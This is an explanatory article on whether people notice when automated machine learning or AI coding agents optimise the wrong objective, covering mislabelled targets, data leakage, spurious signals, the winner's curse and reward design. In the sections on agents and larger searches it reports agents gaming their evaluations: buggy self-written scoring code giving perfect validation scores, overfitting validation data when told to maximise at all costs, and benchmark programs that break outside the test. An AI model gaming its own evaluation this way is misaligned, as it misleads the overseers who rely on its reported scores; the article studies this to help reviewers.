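# Human review of automated machine learning: do people notice when the system optimises the wrong objective, and which interface features help?

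## How automated model-building works and where people review it

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that searches for a good machine-learning model and its settings, given some data and a measure of success. A machine-learning model is a program that a computer fits to examples. A bank, for instance, can use past customers' records to build one that predicts which new customers will accept an offer. A specialist working by hand prepares the data, picks a learning algorithm, adjusts it, tests the result and starts again, many times over. AutoML automates this trial and error. More recently, AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code on their own, have started doing the same work with much more freedom.

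The search finds whichever model scores best on a metric that a person has chosen. If the metric is a poor stand-in for what that person wanted, the search can run correctly and still deliver the wrong model with an excellent score. Nothing in the search will reveal this, so a person has to notice. How often people notice, and which displays, questions and checks help them, depends a good deal on what they see and when, which in turn depends on how the search works.

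### From a table to a model

The bank example comes from Microsoft's introductory no-code tutorial for the AutoML tool in Azure, its cloud service. The user uploads a table of bank-marketing data. The target, which is the column to predict, is named y and records whether the customer took out a fixed-term deposit. The user also picks a metric, which is the rule for scoring a model's predictions. The most familiar metric is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. Finally, the user sets a budget, which limits how long the search may run.

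The software then builds many pipelines, each made up of all the steps from raw data to finished model, including data preparation, model choice, tuning and evaluation. According to Microsoft's *What is automated machine learning (AutoML)?*, the service tries different algorithms with different selections of features (the input columns, or quantities computed from them), scores each resulting model on the chosen metric, and stops when it meets the user's exit criteria. The user gets a recommended model and a list of the other candidates with their scores.

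Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, wrote this search down as a single optimisation problem. Earlier work had mostly treated the choice of algorithm and the choice of its settings separately, and they were surprised to find no sign that anyone had posed the two together. Their tool covered all 39 classification algorithms in WEKA, an open-source collection, and each algorithm has settings of its own, called hyperparameters, that someone must fix before learning starts. An example is the number of neurons in a layer of a neural network. The combined problem is to find

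$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, \mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, \mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

The symbols are easiest to take from the right:

- $\mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{train}}$ and $\mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}$ are two parts of the user's data. The algorithm learns from the training part, and the software tests the result on the validation part.
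- $k$ is the number of times the software repeats this with a different split, and $i$ counts the repeats. With 1,000 rows and $k = 10$, each repeat trains on 900 rows and validates on the other 100, so that every row serves once for validation. This is $k$-fold cross-validation.
- $A^{(j)}_{\lambda}$ is the $j$-th algorithm on the menu, run with the settings $\lambda$.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the number the software computes on the validation part. In Auto-WEKA it is the share of rows that the model classifies wrongly. The sum divided by $k$ is the average loss over all the splits.
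- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all the algorithms on the menu, and $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of all settings that the $j$-th of them allows.
- "argmin" means the choice that makes the average loss smallest. The stars mark the winning algorithm and its winning settings, and the sign $\in$ allows for ties.

Trying every combination would take far too long, so Auto-WEKA uses a statistical model of how the loss depends on the settings to choose which combination to try next. One rule for choosing is expected improvement. If the lowest error so far is 12%, a combination that would reach 10% counts as an improvement of two points, and one that would reach 15% counts as zero. The software favours the combination whose improvement is largest on average, given the results so far. It trains that candidate, measures the loss, updates the statistical model and repeats the process until the time runs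 out. Then it returns the combination with the lowest measured loss.

The bank's purpose for the deposit model enters the formula in only two places, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ and the data $\mathcal{D}$. Together these make up the objective, the number that the search maximises or minimises, computed on given data against given labels (the recorded answers, here the entries in column y). The rest of the formula is the list of options and the arithmetic. To check whether the objective is right, a reviewer therefore has to look at the metric and the data, while the winning algorithm is mostly irrelevant.

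### Agents that rewrite the code

The menu is the main limit of classical AutoML, since somebody has to draw it up beforehand. An agent can write any program it likes. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe one such agent, and their formula is much shorter:

$$s^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{s \in \mathcal{S}} h(s)$$

Here $s$ is a candidate solution, in practice a Python script that trains a model; $\mathcal{S}$ is the space of all such scripts; $h$ is the objective, which gives each script a score such as validation accuracy; and $s^*$ is the script with the highest score. ("argmax" replaces "argmin" only because a high score is now good.)

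AIDE begins by drafting several scripts. It runs each one, records the script and its score in a tree, and uses a fixed rule to choose what to work on next. If a script has crashed, the language model tries to repair it. Otherwise, the model usually proposes a single change to the best working script, such as a different optimiser, so that any difference in the score has one cause. After a set number of rounds, AIDE returns the best-scoring script in the tree. On 16 prediction contests from the website Kaggle, AIDE running on GPT-4 Turbo, a now outdated language model, beat 51% of the human entrants on average, compared with 35% for a conventional AutoML tool that had ten minutes to search.

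A second design, now generally called autoresearch, starts from a working program and tries to improve it. *autoresearch*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), is a small and much-copied version. An agent edits one file, which contains a small language model and its training code. It trains the model for exactly five minutes, keeps the edit only if the validation score improves, and then tries something else. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same loop in seven steps. The decision step compares two numbers, committing the change if the metric improved and rolling it back if it got worse. According to the software vendor Verdent, Karpathy's instructions make a small exception, which is that a tiny gain is not worth keeping if it makes the code ugly.

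For a reviewer, the larger change is who controls the objective. In Auto-WEKA, the splits and the loss are set outside the search, so no choice of algorithm can alter them. AIDE's scripts carry out part of their own evaluation. The agent decides how to divide the data for validation, and the system reads the score from what the script prints, so some of $h$ is code that the agent wrote. Karpathy separates the evaluation from the agent's code by putting it, along with the data preparation, in a second file that the agent is instructed not to change. His description mentions no other barrier, and he also advises users to "disable all permissions" before they start. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement in which agents submit their experiments and an external evaluator measures the results.

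### Before, during and after the search

A reviewer here is anyone who sets, steers, checks or approves the work of an automated pipeline. Reviewers can do this at three points.

Before the search, someone sets the objective. In Azure's no-code interface, as Microsoft describes it, the user chooses the task type and target column on one screen, and can use a panel of advanced settings to choose the cross-validation method, exclude algorithms and set criteria for stopping early. Driverless AI, a commercial AutoML product from H2O.ai, offers a choice of scorer and three settings, for accuracy, time and interpretability. Its manual page *Tips 'n Tricks* recommends trying several scorers and studying how they affect the models. A user can fill in either form within minutes. With an autoresearch agent such as Karpathy's, the user instead writes a page of instructions in a text file and normally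 does not edit the code.

Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024), several of whom build AutoML systems, doubt in *Position* that people can get this step right in one go. They argue that fairness, robustness and interpretability often matter a great deal in an application but are hard to write into a single metric in advance, and that practitioners are often unaware of their own constraints until they see some results. A domain expert, such as the bank's marketing manager, knows what the model is for but may know little about metrics, while a data scientist may understand the metrics but know little about the model's purpose. Yet the usual design is what they call a "press-the-button-once system" that returns a single model.

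During the search, a reviewer can watch the run and perhaps stop it or change its direction. The Driverless AI manual page *Running an Experiment* describes a typical screen. It shows the current stage of the run, the validation score at each iteration, the processor and memory load and, for classification tasks, charts such as the ROC curve, which plots how many true cases a model finds against how many false ones it picks up. It also ranks the features by importance. Only this ranking shows what the model relies on, so an attentive reviewer might use it to spot a prediction based on a column the model should not use.

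Agents leave people less room to steer, partly by design. Karpathy's instruction file, as quoted by Verdent, includes the instruction "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue", since the human may well be asleep. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a coding agent searches for models that are accurate and easy to interpret. Whenever it stops, an automatic "Continue" prompt restarts it, until the user decides that it has done enough, typically after 50 to 200 iterations. For people who want to watch, the display in *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) shows each AIDE run of 30 scripts as a set of branching trees, so that they can see which drafts the agent repaired and which it went on to improve.

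Some evidence suggests that an agent's stated reasons for its changes are a less reliable guide for reviewers late in a run. *Rehearse* (2026) gave a language model 296 pairs of proposed changes, each containing one change that had raised the metric and one that had not, and asked it to pick the successful change from the written rationales. When the model gave a firm verdict, it was right 79.5% of the time overall. As successful changes accumulated, its accuracy fell from 82.8% to 56.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it kept giving verdicts. People might do better with the same rationales, but the experiment did not test them.

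After the search, someone accepts a model or sends it back. Microsoft's *Evaluate automated machine learning experiment results* describes how the user goes from a list of candidate models to one model's page, where tick-boxes bring up further metrics and charts. Some tools also offer optional checks. Azure can run the recommended model on held-out data, which is kept out of the search and used only to test its result. Microsoft labels this feature experimental. Driverless AI can compute every applicable score for a finished model, whichever scorer guided the search.

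After an agent has run overnight, the reviewer can read the changed code and a run log, which is the full record of the agent's commands, outputs and notes. One of Karpathy's charts, reproduced on the website Garry's List, has a dot for each of 83 experiments, green for the 15 that the agent kept and grey for the rest. Such a chart is quick to read but shows only scores. Reading the code changes takes longer. At three minutes each, the changes from a night of 100 experiments would take five hours to read. Reading only the kept changes would take under an hour if the agent kept the same proportion as in Karpathy's chart. Karpathy confines the agent to one file partly to keep its changes reviewable.

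European law will soon require some human oversight of this kind. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to spot anomalies, override an output or stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Article 14 concerns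 the period when a system is in use, so it applies most directly to the finished model and much less to the earlier choice of metric.

### A wrong objective and a poor search

The score that a model $s$ gets on the objective is $h(s)$, and $g(s)$ is how well the model serves the real goal, meaning what the people responsible want it to achieve in use. Usually nobody can compute $g$ during the search; if they could, they would optimise it instead. An objective is *mis-specified* when the search could reach a model with a high $h(s)$ and a low $g(s)$. One run under a mis-specified objective may still return a decent model, but the next run, with a bigger budget, may not.

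In the bank example, if nine customers in ten decline the deposit and the user picks accuracy as the metric, a model that answers "no" for every customer is right 90% of the time. The sales staff wanted a list of people worth calling, but they receive an empty one. Here $h$ is high and $g$ is near its minimum.

Now suppose the user instead scores each model by the number of subscribers among the 500 customers it ranks highest, which is close to what the sales staff need. The search stops after two minutes and returns a model that finds 80 subscribers, when a longer search would have produced one that finds 200. The bank again gets a poor model, but this time the objective is correct and the search has optimised it badly. More time, more data or a more capable agent will help with this fault. They won't fix a wrong objective, and they can make the result worse, because a stronger search is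 better at finding high-scoring models of every kind, including useless ones.

A mis-specified objective is also harder for reviewers to spot on the screen, because it shows up as a good score, whereas poor optimisation tends to show up as a disappointing one.

Held-out data protects against lucky results, but not against a wrong objective. When a search tries hundreds of candidates on the same validation rows, the winner has probably benefited from chance patterns in those rows, a danger that Jiang and colleagues mention for conventional tuning, and its score will drop on fresh rows. But if the fresh rows come from the same table and the metric stays the same, the model that always answers "no" will be 90% accurate on them too. Other scores would expose it, since it finds no subscribers at all, but only if somebody opens the page that shows them. Even then, every score on the page uses the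 same label column, y. If the bank never really cared about deposit sign-ups (it may have wanted customers who stay), all the scores can be high even though the model misses the bank's goal. Metrics, labels and data can each fail to match the real goal, and some mismatches are far easier to see than others.

### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Two rates measure how well a reviewer detects faulty cases. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty cases that the reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound cases that the reviewer flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who flags every case has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

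In an invented example, a company builds 1,000 models, and 50 of them have the wrong objective. Its reviewer catches 60% of those 50 and wrongly flags 20% of the other 950.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound objective | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 flagged models, 30 really are faulty, which is about 14%. Six warnings in seven are mistaken, even though the reviewer is plainly better than chance. Sound models outnumber faulty ones by nineteen to one, so a modest rate of error on the sound ones swamps the true finds. In general, if a share $p$ of the models is faulty, the catch rate is $c$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of flags that are correct is

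$$\frac{c\,p}{c\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The formula also shows that, in the example, reducing false alarms can raise the share of correct flags more than catching more faulty models does. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 90% lifts that share only from 14% to 19%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5%, with the catch rate still at 60%, lifts it to 39%. But cutting false alarms still leaves 20 faulty models undetected, so where one bad model can do serious damage, a company may prefer the higher catch rate and accept the extra checking. An on-screen warning that makes people more suspicious of every model will tend to raise both rates, which would look like a success in a study that reports only the catch rate.

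Nobody appears to have published these two rates for the most relevant case, in which researchers plant a wrong objective in an AutoML tool and count how many users catch it. The evidence comes from related tasks in which people have written objectives, inspected models that learned the wrong thing, compared reward functions and read the logs of AI agents. What counts as a "catch" differs slightly between these tasks.

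## The ways an optimised metric departs from the real goal

An objective can depart from the real goal in five main ways. The label may record the wrong thing, or the metric may weigh errors wrongly. The test data may leak information, or come from people and conditions unlike those the model will be used on. The model may score well by using a spurious signal, which is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Finally, the metric may leave out things that the people responsible care about, such as fairness, robustness or cost. Each of these faults changes which model scores best, and the search keeps that model, so it can exploit a fault without looking for one.

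### The wrong target label

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

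The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted their medical costs for the coming year. Cost seemed a reasonable proxy because sick people cost more on average and insurers record costs carefully. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably partly because of poorer access to care and lower trust in the health system. An accurate forecast of cost will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one. Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this, and a better model search would only have reproduced the difference more accurately.

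The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with a median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Among those in the top 5% of risk scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A reviewer who compared predicted costs with actual costs, even separately by race, would have approved the algorithm.

The researchers found the fault by using a second measure, the number of active chronic conditions in each patient's health record. At the score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the list from 17.7% to 46.5%.

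A real replacement would change the share less, since it has to predict health from the previous year's records. When the researchers trained new models on different labels, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% under the model that predicted total cost and 26.7% under the one that predicted chronic conditions. The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they kept the inputs and the training process and changed only the label, to an index that combined health with cost. By the manufacturer's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new label reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

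Primary care doctors reviewed the algorithm's output. For patients above the 55th percentile of risk, they received background information and decided whether to suggest the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling people at random, at the same rate within each band of scores, would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%. So the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. This is weak evidence about whether people can catch a wrong objective, because nobody had asked the doctors to look for one. They were judging patients one at a time, and this kind of skew is hard to see in a single patient.

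### The wrong weighting of errors

Here the label is correct, but the metric gives the same weight to mistakes that differ in seriousness. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients are ill and a search has produced two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed | 200 | 40 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 0 | 460 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 95% |
| Cost, if a miss counts as 20 false alarms | 4,000 | 1,260 |

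Model A flags nobody, like the bank's model that always predicted "no". It makes 200 mistakes against B's 500, so A ranks first by accuracy, even though B finds 160 of the 200 ill patients. The last row counts each miss 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, which gives totals of 40 × 20 + 460 = 1,260 for B and 200 × 20 = 4,000 for A.

The choice between A and B does not depend on the exact figure of 20. If a miss is $r$ times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm, measured in false alarms, is $200r$ for A and $40r + 460$ for B. The two are equal when $r$ is about 2.9, and B is better for any higher value. Accuracy treats both errors as equally bad ($r = 1$). A reviewer who doesn't know whether a missed illness is 10 or 50 times as bad as a needless follow-up test can still reject A, because both values are above 2.9.

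When the search optimises accuracy, a candidate model has to make fewer than 200 mistakes in total to beat one that labels everyone healthy. Candidates that find many ill patients usually raise a few hundred false alarms too, so the search discards them. The winning score will look excellent but be suspiciously close to the share of healthy people in the data. A table of the two kinds of error, like the one above, exposes the problem. Switching to another standard metric may not fix it, because the relative harm of the two errors is a medical judgement that the data don't contain.

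Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 reviews of errors in research that uses machine learning. Four of the reviews reported studies that used a metric unsuited to the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of using accuracy on data with a rare class.

### Test data that leak or do not resemble use

Data leakage occurs when a model is trained or tested with information it will not have in use. Suppose the bank's table includes the length of each sales call. Customers who are about to sign up stay on the line, so call length predicts sign-ups very well, but the bank can't know it before dialling. A search will favour the pipelines that rely most on call length, and their high scores will not hold up when the bank uses them. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a similar published case, a model that predicted high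 blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it.

A leak can also come from the order of the data preparation steps, rather than from any one column. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in a few lines of code. The code generates 200 rows of random numbers with 10,000 columns and labels each row at random, so no model can do better than 50%. It then keeps the 25 columns that best match the labels, and only afterwards splits the rows into training and test sets. The resulting model scores 76%. Among 10,000 random columns, some are bound to match the labels by luck, and because the selection used all the rows, the chosen columns also match the test labels. Selecting the columns after the split, from the training rows alone, would have removed the leak.

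In the 22 reviews, which covered 17 scientific fields, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage. By May 2024, an updated list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* contained 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts include only known cases, and we can't calculate an overall rate from them because the reviews selected papers in such different ways.

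Yang and colleagues come closer to measuring how often leaks occur. They wrote a program that traces how data flow through a notebook, a document that combines code with its output, and ran it on 107,603 public notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub. It found at least one leak in 29.6% of them. The rate was highest, at 33.0%, in notebooks that looked like student assignments, but even tutorials had a rate of 16.2%. The true overall rate may be higher, because the program misses about a third of the leaks that people find by hand and rarely raises a false alarm. The researchers also labelled a sample of 100 notebooks themselves and found a leak in 40.

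Leaks can be common without doing much damage, though. When Yang and colleagues repaired some of the notebooks, the accuracy often barely changed. For instance, computing a column's average over all the rows is technically a leak, but it gives the model almost no information. The program also doesn't check for leaks that depend on what the data mean, such as the length of the sales call, and those can be the most damaging.

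Kapoor and Narayanan's detailed study of civil war prediction shows the damage more clearly. They found 12 papers that tested their predictions on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four had leaks, and only those four claimed a large advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Once the leaks were fixed, the advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All four had appeared in leading journals, and according to Princeton University's page, nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers. A 2023 post in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, mentions a cancer study in *Nature* that had been cited more than 600 times before anyone found its leak.

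Leaks can be hard to find even when the reviewer has the code. In the notebooks with leaks in data preparation, an average of 293 lines separated the source of the leak from the place where the model used the data. One of the researchers labelled the 100 sample notebooks by hand, looking only for leaks, and still got seven wrong at first.

Test data can also mislead when the code has no leak, if the test cases are easier than real ones. Kapoor and Narayanan, who count this as leakage too, mention a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose, so the model was tested on an easier task than a clinic faces. Another study made a claim about new patients but used images from the same patients in both the training and the test data.

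To find these faults, a reviewer needs to know when each column is filled in and how the rows were divided into training and test data. Kapoor and Narayanan turn these checks into a 21-question form, which would have revealed the leaks in all four civil war papers. Some AutoML tools also warn of suspected leaks. Researchers have planted leaks in tasks for AI agents to see how the agents respond. The most direct check is to score the model on data collected later or elsewhere, under the conditions in which it will be used.

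### Reliance on a spurious signal

Kapoor and Narayanan also describe models that detected pneumonia in medical images from one hospital but failed on images from another, because the hospitals produced images slightly differently. A person reading the images would hardly notice these differences, but an automated search can raise its score considerably by selecting models that rely on them.

In an invented example, a developer pools 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals. The first hospital treats severe cases, and 800 of its X-rays show pneumonia. Only 100 from the second do. Suppose a model learns only to recognise the first hospital's scanner. It labels every X-ray from the first hospital "pneumonia" and every one from the second "healthy", so it is right 800 + 900 times out of 2,000, or 85%. Ranked by accuracy, it would place above a model that really detects pneumonia but is right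 83% of the time.

As in the bank example, held-out images from the same pool would only confirm the 85%. Scoring each hospital separately would reveal the problem. The model flags everyone at the first hospital, healthy or ill, and misses all 100 cases at the second, so it cannot tell sick patients from healthy ones at either. This check takes little work, but somebody has to think of dividing the data by hospital, and the table has to record which hospital each image came from. Otherwise, the reviewer needs images from a third hospital or some view of what the model relies on. Several experiments have tested whether explanations of a model help people spot such a signal.

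The same signal can be legitimate in one task and spurious in another. A postcode may be a sensible input for predicting flood damage but a poor one for predicting whether an applicant will be good at a job. Judging whether a signal is legitimate requires knowledge of the subject, which no statistic computed from the data can supply.

### Goals left out of the metric

Sometimes the label, the error weights and the test data are all sound, but the metric covers too little. The search then ignores everything the metric leaves out. If one candidate scores 91.2% and takes two seconds to answer, and another scores 91.1% and takes a hundredth of a second, the search returns the slow one, even if the difference in score matters to nobody. Lindauer and colleagues cite two user studies in which practitioners had several aims besides accuracy, such as understanding the model better, but their tuning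 tools optimised only predictive performance.

Robustness is easy to leave out of a metric because a test always uses particular inputs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) gives an example from KernelBench, a benchmark in which AI agents speed up small programs for graphics chips. The benchmark times each program on one fixed input, so an agent can score well with a program that breaks or slows down outside the test.

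The label experiment by Obermeyer and colleagues also shows that models can be similar as predictors but differ in fairness. Across the three models they trained, the patients in the top 3% accounted for 12.1% to 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% to 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, but the Black share of that group nearly doubled from one model to another. A search that compares such models on a single score will determine the racial make-up of the programme as a side effect.

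Reviewers can't tell from the winning model's score that the metric leaves out a goal. Measuring the missing quantity for several of the top candidates helps, because there is often another model that scores only slightly lower on the metric and does much better on the other goals. Lindauer and colleagues suggest multi-objective optimisation, in which the software optimises several measures at once. This works only for goals that somebody has thought of and can measure.

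### Why a larger search makes the gap worse

A candidate's score is its true quality plus some error. A search that keeps the best score out of many tends to select candidates that are good and whose error is positive, so on average the winner is worse than its score suggests. Economists call this the winner's curse in auctions. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01.

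Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the effect. In its simplest form, the winner's score overstates its true quality on average by

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}\;\kappa_K$$

Here $s$ is the spread (standard deviation) of true quality among the candidates, $e$ is the spread of the errors, and $\kappa_K$ is the average value of the largest of $K$ random draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. The formula assumes that quality and errors are independent and both follow bell curves.

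If candidate models vary by 1 point in true quality and the errors in their scores vary by 2, the highest-scoring of 4 will score about 2.3 points above the average candidate, of which 0.5 is real and 1.8 is error. The highest-scoring of 16 will score 4.0 points above average, of which 0.8 is real and 3.2 is error. The larger search finds a better model, but it increases the gap between score and quality much more than it increases quality.

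When the error comes from luck in the validation rows, more rows will shrink it. Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite whenever it scored better. With 16 questions for scoring the rewrites, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

Luck usually does little harm in conventional AutoML. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed the records of several large tuning studies to see how often a search ended with a worse model than an earlier leading candidate. This did not happen in about 60% of the runs, but in about 10% the final model was worse than even the first one tried. These figures exclude runs in which tuning never helped noticeably. Longer searches raised the risk, though with diminishing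 effect, while larger datasets and repeated cross-validation lowered it.

AI agents can also avoid overfitting to the validation set. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let agents search freely on eight datasets, each with a large validation set. They then gave a fresh agent the training data and a summary of the winning strategy that was only 32 tokens (roughly, words) long. The fresh agent largely matched the original result, which would be hard to do if that result had depended on quirks of the validation rows. When the researchers instead gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

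The error can also be systematic. The formula still applies if $e$ measures how unevenly a wrong label or a spurious signal inflates the candidates' scores. A bias that raises every score equally does not change the ranking, but where the biases differ, as *Decision System Engineering* points out, the winner is selected partly for its bias. More validation rows do not reduce this part of the error. A model trained on the wrong label would even pass the test with the 32-token summary, because the fresh agent trains on the same label.

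*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a fitted model predicts how well each dose of a treatment works. The model is accurate on average, and the researchers evaluate it on separate data, but it is wrong in a small region that includes the maximum dose. Its predicted benefit keeps rising with the dose, whereas the real benefit peaks and then falls to zero at the maximum. An optimiser that relies on the model therefore chooses the maximum dose. The predicted benefit is close to the best that any dose could achieve, but the actual benefit is zero.

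Real quality can therefore fall as the search continues, which the simple formula does not allow for. *Decision System Engineering* cites a study in which picking the best candidate from larger and larger pools kept raising the proxy score, while a more trustworthy score peaked and then declined.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, found that long searches stalled in an AI agent that Meta built for Kaggle contests. When the agents split the data and reported the scores themselves, the system beat about 57% of human entrants after 24 hours and 56% after 72. The researchers then fixed the split, hid the labels and moved the scoring outside the agents' control, and the figures rose to 72% and 76%. They attribute the stall to lucky splits and faulty evaluation code. Sometimes a bug gave a program a perfect validation score whatever the data, and no correctly scored program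 could then beat it. A search that tries thousands of programs has thousands of chances to hit such a bug.

### What reveals each fault

Most of the evidence that exposes these faults is not in the score that guided the search, and some of it is not in the data at all.

| Fault | What the score looks like | Evidence that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target label | Good, and accurate for the recorded label in every group | A second, independent measure of the real goal, compared at equal scores |
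| Wrong weighting of errors | High, but close to the share of the commonest answer | Counts of each kind of error, and a rough cost ratio from someone who knows the subject |
| Test data that leak or do not resemble use | Often surprisingly high, sometimes unremarkable | The time at which each column gets its value, the way the rows were split, and a test on data from actual use |
| Spurious signal | High on data from the same source, much lower elsewhere | Separate scores for each source or group, data from a new source, and a view of what the model relies on |
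| Goals left out of the metric | High, often with close rivals | Direct measurements of fairness, robustness and cost for several top candidates |

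## How well people write the objective in the first place

Few experiments have checked the objectives people write against a known right answer. The most detailed one comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Somebody writes a reward function, a rule that scores each step, and the program learns to maximise the total score. The reward function does the job of the metric in AutoML, except that its author usually makes up the scores instead of picking a metric from a menu.

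### Thirty experts and four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning to train a simulated creature in a task called Hungry Thirsty. The creature lives for 200 steps on a small grid, with food in one corner, water in another and walls in between. On each step it can move one square, eat or drink. Eating keeps hunger away for one step, and the creature can't eat while it is thirsty. Drinking ends the thirst, which has a 10% chance of returning on each later step. The best plan is to eat until it gets thirsty, walk to the water, drink and walk back.

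The true performance measure was the number of steps on which the creature was not hungry. Participants did not have to work this out, because the instructions told them to get the creature to eat as much as possible. Their job was to fill in four numbers, $[a, b, c, d]$, one for each state the creature could be in:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | $a$ | $b$ |
| Fed | $c$ | $d$ |

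The reward $[0, 0, 1, 1]$ copies the true measure exactly.

Participants also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and had 55 minutes to train as many creatures as they liked before submitting their best attempt. During training, the screen plotted the true measure and the total of the participant's own reward, and showed a map of where the creature spent its time. "Expert" is a slightly generous label for this group, since most were PhD students, seven were undergraduates, and passing an in-depth course was enough to qualify.

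Booth and colleagues tested each reward by computing the best possible behaviour under it and checking whether that behaviour fed the creature as well as the best behaviour under the true measure. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. A reward had to work in every layout, so 16 (53%) failed to encode the task.

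Every available algorithm could learn from $[0, 0, 1, 1]$, so participants could have copied the true measure. Instead, 97% of them added rewards or penalties to guide the creature towards its goal. This practice, called reward shaping, is reasonable in harder tasks, where a program might almost never reach the goal by chance. Here it was unnecessary and gave participants more ways to make mistakes.

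The set-up suggests two reasons why so many people got the reward wrong even with the true measure plotted in front of them. The software placed the food and water at random for each new creature, so someone who trained only a few might never have seen the hardest layout. Also, the marking was based on what a perfect learner would do, while a real training run can stop well short of the behaviour that the reward favours. A faulty reward can therefore look fine in a short trial and fail when a stronger learner optimises it.

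### Why sensible values can add up to the wrong behaviour

Booth and colleagues trace most of the faulty rewards to how participants thought about the four numbers. In their remarks during the session, 83% of participants rated each state on its own, with being fed and not thirsty as best, being hungry and thirsty as worst, and the other two in between. But the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over the creature's whole life, so it also matters how long the creature can stay in each state. One participant who reasoned this way chose $[-1.0, 0.3, -0.35, 1.0]$, for which the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever.

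An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the food is six steps from the water, and the author of the reward chooses these values:

- fed and not thirsty: 1.0
- hungry and not thirsty: 0.9
- hungry and thirsty: −1

Each value looks sensible, and the state the author wants has the highest value. We can compare a creature that feeds properly with one that never leaves the water. A creature has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step, so this takes ten steps on average.

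| Behaviour | Stage | Average steps | Value per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding cycle | Walk to the food | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| | Eat until thirsty | 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| | Walk back, thirsty | 6 | −1 | −6.0 |
| | **Whole cycle** | **22** | **0.43** | **9.4** |
| Staying at the water | Wait, not thirsty | 10 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
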